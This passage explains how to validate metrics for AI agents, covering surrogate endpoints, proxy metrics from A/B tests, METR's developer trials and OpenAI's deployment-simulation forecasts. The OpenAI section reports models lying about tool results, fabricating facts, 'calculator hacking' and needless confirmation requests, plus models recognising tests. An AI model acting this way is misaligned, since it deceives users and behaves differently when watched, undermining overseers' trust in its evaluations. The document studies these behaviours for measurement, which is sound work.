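Experts don't have to review everything to correct an automatic score. Suppose the online shop's agent handles 10,000 test tickets and closes 90% of them. The owner has an expert check a random 200 of the closed tickets and 50 of the others. The expert finds that the agent truly resolved 176 of the closed tickets (88%) and 4 of the others (8%). The estimated share of all tickets resolved is

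0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.80

The estimate has a margin of error of about 4 points at 95% confidence. Without the automatic grader, the expert would need to check about 360 randomly chosen tickets to get the same precision. The grader saves the expert only a modest amount of checking because ticket closure is a poor predictor of whether the agent resolved the ticket. A more accurate grader would save more.

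Experts need to review both the patches that pass the tests and those that fail. METR reviewed mostly patches that had passed, and used 31 that had failed to estimate how often the tests reject good work. It found a wrongly rejected patch in one of 27 tasks, or 3.7%. Applying that rate to all the failed patches would raise the average unadjusted acceptance rate by less than two points. But one case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%, which would add eight points and roughly halve the adjusted gap. METR also didn't choose the failed patches at random, and OpenAI's audit found overly strict tests elsewhere in the benchmark. Reviewing a larger random sample of failed patches would have settled this with little extra work.

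The correction applies only to the agent and the mix of tickets that were sampled. When either changes, the owner should draw a new sample from current tickets, with enough disputed charges to estimate the resolution rate for those separately. She should also have two experts check some of the same tickets. Their disagreements would show how much the estimate depends on who did the checking, though both could still judge a ticket resolved when the customer's problem later came back.

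## Randomised experiments that test short-term metrics against outcomes

An expert who reviews a ticket today can't know whether the customer will write again next month about the same problem. To find out, the shop could run what online companies call an A/B test, giving a random half of its customers a new version of the agent and following both halves for two months. Because customers are assigned at random, a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from the new version. But two months is a long time to wait to judge every change, so the owner would prefer a surrogate, an early or cheap measurement that predicts a change's effect on a later outcome. Doctors have relied on surrogates for decades, though one of them failed badly.

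### Heart drugs that improved the measurement

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the wrong part of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* that these beats are a risk factor for death. Doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress them. Patients with fewer extra beats lived longer, so it seemed obvious that suppressing the beats would save lives.

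The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. It covered 1,498 patients who had at least six extra beats an hour. The doctors first checked that a drug suppressed the beats in each patient, so the treatment had already succeeded on the short-term metric. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 to a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on the placebo (3.5%) had died, according to NEJM Journal Watch (1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo. The organisers stopped this part of the trial early.

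Doctors could use extra beats to identify patients at higher risk of death, but the correlation didn't show that removing the beats would save lives. A badly damaged heart may both produce more extra beats and be more likely to fail. If so, removing the beats would leave the damage in place, which would explain why the drugs didn't help. But the drugs also did harm, so they must have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't capture. The trial didn't establish how.

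### Prentice's criterion

The same reversal can happen to the online shop. Suppose its surrogate is whether a customer stays silent for a week after talking to the agent, and the outcome is whether the problem is still solved after two months. The new agent gives long, confident answers that persuade some customers that nothing can be done for them. These figures are invented:

| | Current agent | New agent |
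|---|---|---|
| Customers who stay silent | 70% | 80% |
| Problem solved, among silent customers | 90% | 75% |
| Problem solved, among those who write again | 30% | 30% |
| Problem solved, all customers | 72% | 66% |

With either agent, silent customers are far more likely to have had their problem solved. Yet the new agent raises the share of silent customers by 10 percentage points and lowers the share of solved problems by 6. Statisticians call this combination of a positive correlation and opposite effects the surrogate paradox.

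In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate would need to avoid it. He wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to be a valid test for an effect on the outcome as well. Let Z be the treatment (here, the version of the agent), S the surrogate and Y the outcome. His main criterion is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

The main criterion is that once you know the surrogate S, also knowing the treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome Y. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* lists the remaining conditions, that the treatment affects both S and Y and that Y depends on S. Silence fails the main criterion because there is a 90% chance that a silent customer's problem was solved with the current agent, but only a 75% chance with the new one.

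The owner could calculate those two percentages only after waiting two months for the outcome under both agents. By then she no longer needed a surrogate for this change, and a surrogate that meets the criteria for one treatment can fail them for the next. This is probably why *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical trials, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

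A surrogate can fail the criterion even if the treatment affects the outcome only through that surrogate. Suppose easy-going customers tend to stay silent and to have simple problems. If a new agent persuades some less easy-going customers to stay silent too, the silent group will include more people with hard problems, and silence will be a weaker sign of a good outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such hidden common causes lead analysts to overestimate long-term effects. A company could see engagement rise in an experiment while the change was driving customers away.

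### Combining early measurements into a surrogate index

One early measurement rarely captures everything a change does. In 2019 the economist Susan Athey and her co-authors proposed combining many of them into a surrogate index. The shop would take its records of past customers and fit a model that predicts the two-month outcome from several early measurements S (silence, a new order, a request for a human) and from what it knew about each customer beforehand, X:

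μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X], estimated from past customers

It would then run the new experiment for a week, compute μ for every customer in it, and compare the averages:

estimated effect = average μ with the new agent − average μ with the current agent

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this method. First, nothing unmeasured may influence both which customers get the new agent and how they fare. Second, the early measurements must together satisfy Prentice's criterion, given X. Third, the link between those measurements and the outcome must be the same for past customers as for those in the experiment, an assumption economists call comparability. Randomising the new experiment guarantees the first assumption but does nothing to secure the other two.

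In the example above, an index built on silence alone would predict that 78% of the new agent's customers had their problem solved (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30). It would show a gain of 6 points when there was actually a loss of 6. Adding a measurement that detects discouraged customers, such as whether they order again, could correct the error. More measurements generally make Prentice's criterion more plausible, but they don't make comparability hold.

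Distribution shift can break comparability even when the new agent has no hidden effects. Suppose a customer's silence helps predict whether their problem was solved for simple requests but not for disputed charges, because customers disputing a charge expect to wait for their bank and stay silent whatever happens. The table gives the share of customers whose problem was solved, assuming both kinds of customer stay silent equally often.

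| | Stayed silent | Wrote again |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 95% | 20% |
| Disputed charges | 70% | 70% |
| Past mix (80% simple, 20% disputed) | 90% | 30% |
| New mix (40% simple, 60% disputed) | 80% | 50% |

A change that makes ten more customers in every hundred stay silent is worth 6 points under the past mix, since 10% × (90 − 30) = 6, but only 3 under the new mix. The old index still predicts 6, which is twice the actual benefit, so the owner might launch a change that isn't worth making.

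She can fix this by including the ticket type in X. The index then learns a separate link for each type and gives the right answer under any mix. This works only because the links stayed the same. If the shop hides its contact button, customers with simple requests may fall silent without getting help, and she can't tell from the old records how much less their silence now means. Training the agent to raise the index could also break the link, as happens when correlated proxies are optimised.

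Companies have checked the method by waiting for the real outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that targeted customers using only one to six months of revenue didn't detectably beat the existing policy. The index therefore added information that early revenue lacked, though its estimates and those from 18-month revenue may have been too imprecise to show a difference.

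Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran a larger check at Netflix, reported in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used the first 14 days of each test to predict effects measured on day 63, across 1,098 versions of the service. The predicted and measured effects led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule that never reported any effect would agree just as often if only one version in twenty had a significant effect. The predictions identified 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching. This was also an easy case, because Netflix predicted a metric's later value from early readings of the same metric. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, calls this an "autosurrogate".

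### Learning from past experiments

A company with hundreds of finished A/B tests can avoid some of these assumptions by checking which early metrics moved in the same direction as the long-term outcome in those tests. Each test supplies one data point, a pair of treatment effects on the early metric and the outcome. If silence rises in tests where solved problems fall, the comparison will show this, even if silence correlates strongly with the outcome across customers.

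Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. It equals

quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects)

where ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the outcome. The noise is the random error in measuring the proxy's effect, and its variance shrinks in proportion to the number of customers in the experiment.

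Suppose the shop has two candidate proxies. Repeat orders are closely aligned with the outcome (ρ = 0.9) but noisy, with a variance ratio of 8 in an experiment on 10,000 customers. Satisfaction ratings are less aligned (ρ = 0.6) but easier to move, with a variance ratio of 1.25. If true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a proxy gives the right sign with probability ½ + arcsin(quality)/π.

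| Customers in the experiment | Repeat orders: quality / right sign | Satisfaction: quality / right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.30 / 60% | 0.40 / 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.67 / 73% | 0.57 / 69% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.87 / 83% | 0.60 / 70% |

Satisfaction is the better proxy in experiments with fewer than about 42,000 customers, and repeat orders are better in larger ones. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment, even for one shop with one goal. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this idea to the long-term outcome itself (a company's "north star") by deriving weights for the outcome and the proxy that depend on the experiment's size and the proxy's quality.

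To use the formula, the shop has to estimate ρ, and the obvious method gives too high a figure. If chance puts slightly more keen shoppers in the group with the new agent, both repeat orders and the long-term outcome will look better there, although the agent did nothing. The errors in the two effects are therefore correlated. In a simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects had a correlation of 0.2, while the errors had a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance. The correlation between the measured effects would then be

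(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) ≈ 0.53

An analyst who accepted that result would mistake a poor proxy for a decent one. The analyst can estimate the error's contribution from the variation between customers within each experiment, and remove it. This matters in practice because many of the real metrics that Tripuraneni and colleagues examined had errors that correlated at about 0.6 with the errors in the long-term outcome.

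They tried the method on 307 A/B tests of a large recommendation system, combining three metrics into one proxy whose weights changed with the size of the test. On tests held out from the fitting, the proxy had a quality of 0.30, against 0.28 for an earlier way of combining the same metrics and 0.26 for the best single metric. Even 0.30 is low. Under the normal model, it means the proxy has the right sign about 60% of the time. Many of those tests probably had effects too small to matter, and companies usually launch only when a result is statistically significant, which makes a wrong sign less likely. Still, even the best available proxy can leave many decisions only slightly better than chance.

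### Sensitivity and agreement

*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google engineers, compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments. It measured a metric's sensitivity as the share of experiments in which the metric changed significantly, and its agreement as the correlation between an experiment's early effect on the metric and its effect on daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test. More sensitive metrics tended to agree less with the outcome. Early readings of daily active users agreed best but were the least sensitive.

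They then searched for weighted combinations of metrics that were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other combination did better on one property without doing worse on another. The method produces several proxies, and someone still has to choose one. After adopting a proxy, the team checked it in more than 500 new experiments over six months. When daily active users had changed significantly by the end of an experiment, the proxy had detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for early readings of daily active users. The proxy never showed a significant change in the wrong direction, though Zito and colleagues have seen this in under 1% of experiments in other analyses.

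That record covers only the experiments with a significant change in the long-term outcome. The proxy showed significant effects 8.5 times as often as the early readings did. The published figures imply that at least about four in five of the proxy's significant results came from experiments with no significant long-term change to check them against. In those experiments, the outcome moved in the same direction as the proxy on average, which is reassuring about the whole set but not about any one launch.

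All these methods assume that a new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail where conditions change a lot, and Google refits its proxy every five to six months. Small adjustments to a recommendation system probably resemble earlier ones. But replacing a support agent's model with one that can issue refunds on its own is unlike rewording its greeting, so a proxy that worked for a hundred greeting changes is of little use for evaluating the new model.

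### What developers believed about their own speed

People's impressions of an AI tool are also a surrogate, and often the only one a company collects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested such impressions in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

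| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with AI, later believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Yet their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), both with and without AI. Like the count of extra heartbeats, their estimates distinguished well between cases but were wrong about the direction of the treatment's effect.

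Measuring output would have been just as misleading. The developers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work on the tasks where AI was allowed. Becker and colleagues cite field studies that found gains of 14% to 51% in lines of code, saved changes or proposed changes. They note that AI can raise all of these by making code wordier or splitting the same work into more pieces. They avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly deciding whether AI was allowed, and then measuring the time taken to finish it.

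The 95% confidence interval runs from +2% to +39%, so the slowdown could have been trivial. Randomisation balances groups on average, but with only 246 tasks, those assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. The raw difference was 34%, which fell to 19% after a regression adjusted for the developers' own forecasts of difficulty. The developers timed themselves and knew when they were using AI, which could have biased the results, but they thought AI had made them faster, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the time it took.

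Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with the projects and the projects' size. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. These findings don't apply to a newcomer starting a small program, and the researchers say AI may well speed up such work.

### When the participants change their behaviour

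METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% decrease to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new ones (from a 15% decrease to a 9% increase). These estimates suggest that the earlier slowdown has become a speedup, but METR regards the data as very weak evidence of the size of this change.

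By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The true average is 30%. If she submits only the first six, even a perfectly randomised trial would give 10%, because it measures only the tasks she submits. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit.

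After the random assignment, some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. This skews the comparison because the two groups no longer contain the same kind of task. If the abandoned tasks were the long ones, work without AI looks faster than it would have been. Agents that run in the background also made time hard to measure, since developers worked on something else while they waited and couldn't tell how many minutes they had spent on each task.

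METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. The last option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would discourage even more of those who rely on AI from taking part, and it would need more developers for the same precision. Studies without a control group can instead overestimate the time AI saves. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long AI-assisted work would have taken without AI, and calls the result an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something else.

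### Validating a benchmark across versions of an agent

A benchmark score is also a surrogate when a company uses it to predict how much an agent will help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour by METR's automatic scoring. Yet developers who mostly used that model or its predecessor were slower with AI than without it, in a trial where many tasks were about that long. METR suspects that automatic scoring is part of the reason, because it misses the quality faults that reviewers found in the model's patches. The benchmark also measures an agent working alone, while the trial measured a person who had to prompt the agent, wait for it and check what it wrote.

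One trial can reveal such a mismatch but can't show whether higher benchmark scores generally go with better outcomes. For that, a company needs many versions of an agent, each with a randomised estimate of its effect on the outcome. The comparison at Nubank, where versions with fewer test failures earned higher satisfaction, is a step in this direction. With only a few versions, the correlation is very uncertain. If five versions show a correlation of 0.8 between benchmark gains and outcome gains, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.28 to 0.99. With thirty versions, it runs from 0.62 to 0.90. A company that launches four versions a year would need seven and a half years to reach thirty, and by then the early ones may have little in common with its current agent.

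The results of even a large, clean trial apply to the people and treatments in it. After the heart-drug trial, regulators rightly warned against flecainide for patients like those enrolled. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for then extending the warning to people with different heart conditions, whom the trial had not studied. A company can just as easily extend a good result too far, by treating a trial of last year's agent and customers as evidence about this year's.

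Customers in the two groups can also affect each other. If the new agent passes more tickets to the shop's staff, everyone waits longer for a human, including the old agent's customers. The old agent's results get worse too, so the experiment understates the harm. Randomising whole weeks or whole regions reduces this problem but leaves far fewer units to compare.

A shop that updates its agent every month also has to replace each version before the two-month outcome of its test arrives. Zito and colleagues recommend a long-term holdback, a random group of users who get none of the changes launched on the strength of the proxy. Comparing this group with everyone else measures the real combined effect of those launches. The comparison doesn't show which launch caused any harm, and the held-back customers miss any real improvements in the meantime. The old agent also has to keep running unchanged,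 which the shop can't guarantee if an outside provider supplies the model and may retire it.

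## Records from deployed agents and simulated deployment

A company that already runs an agent has records of what real customers asked and how the agent responded. Using these records costs much less than running a randomised trial, but they describe the current agent, and the company usually wants to know about the agent's replacement.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses records of an old model to make forecasts about a new one. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

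1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

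The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concerned dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled both the simulated and the real replies, so the comparison shows how well the simulation predicts the grader's labels. If the grader missed half of all lies in both sets, the forecast could still look accurate.

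The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They revised the forecasts afterwards to make the simulation more realistic, but did so before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. They then checked the forecasts against about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. The table shows five of the 20 results, as rates per 100,000 replies.

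| Misbehaviour | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Eleven of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. Five were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the more dangerous error for someone deciding whether to release a model. The worst forecast, too low by a factor of 21, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

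### Whether the forecasts beat simpler ones

The simplest alternative to simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but it was no better on average by the scoring rule the team had registered (p = 0.66). It did better where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, coming closer in eight of those 11 categories. This advantage is hard to use because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

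Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most of this correlation probably reflects lasting differences between the categories, since fabricated facts are always far more common than extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, calculations from the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

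A stronger comparison is with OpenAI's usual safety test, which consists of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The researchers converted its scores into predicted rates. The simulation's predictions were closer to the actual rates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the test-based forecast after seeing the results. Across three changes of model, 13 rates of harmful content rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of these, and the usual test did so for seven. Three of the usual test's six misses were for extremism, where it found no failures by any of the models and so couldn't show a change.

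To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the replays and the software that serves real users.

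Outside auditors don't have OpenAI's records, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Estimates with that much error can still separate common failures from rare ones, but they would often miss a doubling in a failure's rate.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in three ways, both in real use and in a range of ordinary tests.

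| Measure | Real use | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the record, calls it a test | 5.38% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that this is a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| The model reasons about how someone will check its work | 0.12% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The range in the middle row covers only tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), because the researchers found no such statements in tests of ability. In simulated deployment, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

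These measures don't show how wrong the test scores were. The first shows only that the tests are recognisable, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. The other two miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. But the monitoring models flagged awareness as influencing decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated deployment, which is some evidence for the concern. An online shop can easily reduce the risk by building its tests from real tickets with the names removed.

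### When the agent uses tools

While a chat reply depends mostly on the conversation so far, a support agent's next step may also depend on what is in the order database at that moment. Replaying a ticket with a live refund tool could also pay out real money.

Williams and colleagues instead had a language model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. The simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a library of past tool responses and read-only network services. GPT-5.4 then compared a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had all of them.

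A simulated response can be realistic but wrong. If the simulator shows one payment from a customer who paid twice, a good agent will refuse a refund it should have granted. The sample also covered only sessions for which OpenAI had the full state of the code, which are probably easier to simulate. Adding a new tool causes another problem, because customers won't have asked the old agent for things it couldn't do. The researchers warn against relying on their results when a model gains substantially new abilities.

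### What a clean record says about rare failures

Suppose the shop replays n tickets and the new agent never issues an unjustified refund. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be 1%, or 100 bad refunds a month for a shop that handles 10,000 tickets a month. To rule out more than one bad refund a month, the shop needs 30,000 clean runs. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

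Running 30 tickets 100 times each doesn't give an n of 3,000, because the agent has faced only 30 situations. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, the bound becomes 5/n.

The bound also applies only to the mix of tickets the shop sampled. Suppose 2% of 3,000 replayed tickets contain an unjustified refund request and the agent refuses them all. The upper bound on bad refunds is then 0.1% of all tickets, but only 60 tickets tested the agent on such requests, so it might still grant 5% of them. If customers hear that the agent grants refunds easily and unjustified requests grow to 20% of tickets, bad refunds could reach 1% of all tickets, ten times the original bound.

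Searching for unknown failures requires still more data, because an auditor may overlook a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit of the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times. It found none, and they concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 replies. The 3/n rule would have given a limit of 0.4 per 100,000. The same sort of audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but this is the only test of the audit's sensitivity, and the behaviour was fairly common.

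A disaster that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Evaluators can improve the odds by replaying a larger share of the conversations that seem risky, then adjusting for the extra sampling when they compute the rate. They would still miss a disaster that only a new tool makes possible.

### Tests built from companies' own work

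A company without an agent has no agent records to replay, but it can turn its existing work into tests. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with seven companies in *AlphaEval*, producing 94 tasks in six fields. They spent about a month with each company, watching how its staff worked and agreeing on which parts of the job could stand alone as a task. One company, which runs clinical trials, asked for software to convert documents from one format to another. In meetings, the researchers learned that the job also required working out which visit each rule applied to and checking the results against the trial's other constraints.

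Experts at the companies supplied or checked the answers, using real decisions where they could. In one task, the agent reads 24 résumés and picks six candidates. The grader then compares its choices with the people the company interviewed.

The researchers tested 14 combinations of model and commercial agent product. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (both made by Anthropic), scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex, 11 points lower. The gap was widest in finance (24 points), software (16) and healthcare (13), and under five points in each of the other three fields. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall gap, because three runs in Claude Code gave an interval of about ±1.8 points, although the researchers report no repeated runs for Codex.

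Averaged over all 14 combinations, scores ranged from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources. Random picks in the résumé task would score 25 on average if the company interviewed six people, so 30 is close to guessing if the other hiring tasks are similar. But the answer key contains one company's decisions, and another recruiter might well have chosen differently. The researchers didn't measure how a second recruiter would score, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the agents' errors.

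Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies with AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that a model update or prompt change made their product better, and seven were highly confident. Seven companies had no explicit criteria for judging their product. In 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. The 27 were just over half of the 50 companies invited, all linked to a single startup accelerator, so the results are a poor guide to large firms. They do make it plausible that many small firms update their agents without knowing the effect.

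### More activity and less extra output

Most companies have plenty of records of activity, but AI can increase activity much more than it increases anything a customer would notice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, and merging it adds them to the product.

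The company reached the target in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that adopting AI increased output by a factor of 1.46.

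This design controls for permanent differences between developers and for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, but not for developers' choices about when to start using AI and how much to use it. Someone about to begin a productive project might have adopted AI for that reason. Most of the estimated gain grows with accumulated use, and productive developers accumulate use faster. Simpler estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and not all were statistically significant.

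The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But merged code became less likely to have been reviewed by a colleague, a change that the count of merges doesn't measure. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

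The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, He and colleagues note that many defects don't lead to reversals, and that reversals are a weak indicator of how easy the code will be to maintain. They had no measure of what the extra code achieved for the company's customers.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured software releases and use as well as coding activity. They used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. After developers adopted all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. In four app stores, the number of new apps increased,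 but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not.

The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who was similarly active one year earlier, because current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. Anything else that changed over that year could therefore affect the comparison. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they get busy, but this is less likely to explain the large rise in commits because tests with two non-AI tools found very small effects. The data cover only public projects, and the figure for releases comes from the minority of developers who had released something shortly before adopting.

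The percentages are also averages over developers, so they can differ from the growth in total work. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. If code becomes A times as plentiful while the human effort at the next stage stays the same, their model predicts that output there grows by a factor of

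[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the amount of code, and σ measures how easily extra code can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With θ at an illustrative 0.5, 2.8 times as much code raises output at the next stage by 24%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%. They chose σ to fit the shrinking gains, so the estimate isn't independent evidence that human review is the cause. Wordier code or many trivial projects could produce a similar pattern. In either case, a company that counts commits would greatly overstate how much more software it ships.

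### Rechecking a metric in use

The meaning of the merge count changed within a year, so a check before launch isn't enough. The online shop should draw a fresh random sample of tickets every month and find out what happened to those customers. Suppose it samples 300 tickets and finds two months later that 186 of the problems (62%) are still solved, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points. That share was 80% at launch, while the closure rate has stayed at 90%, so the gap between the two has grown from 10 points to 28.

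The sample has to include customers who don't answer. If only 180 of the 300 reply and 150 of those are satisfied, the shop might report 83% satisfaction. The true share of satisfied customers in the sample could be from 50% to 90%, depending on the other 120. Bank records and later complaints can fill in many of the missing answers.

The shop should next break the sample down by type of ticket. The total change is

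Σ (new share − old share) × old success rate + Σ new share × (new success rate − old success rate)

where each sum runs over the types. The launch figures are the familiar ones: 80% simple requests, with 90% solved, and 20% disputed charges, with 40% solved. The new sample has 120 simple requests with 108 solved (90%) and 180 disputes with 78 solved (43%). The first sum is −20 points and the second is +2, which together make the fall from 80% to 62%. The fall comes entirely from the mix of tickets, so replacing the model would be the wrong response, while sending disputes to staff might help.

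If success had fallen within a type, the shop would have to look for a change in the agent, its tools or the customers. It would also have to refit any surrogate index that relied on the old link between early signals and outcomes. For a sudden change with a known date, the shift adaptation score could summarise how well the agent recovered. Small changes in a rate need some caution, because in OpenAI's records the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next.

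Standards can also change. Several companies that worked with Lu and colleagues raised their requirements as agents improved. A score may then fall only because the graders have become stricter. To check for this, the shop can keep some old tickets and have the current graders judge them again.

It is best to decide in advance when to stop using a metric, because a team that has met its target for a year will be reluctant to give it up. The shop could retire the closure rate if the gap between it and the sampled outcome exceeds the launch gap by more than 5 points two months in a row. With 300 tickets a month and an accurate figure for the launch gap, chance alone would trigger this rule in fewer than one in a thousand pairs of months. A lasting rise of 10 points in the gap would trigger it in about 94% of pairs.

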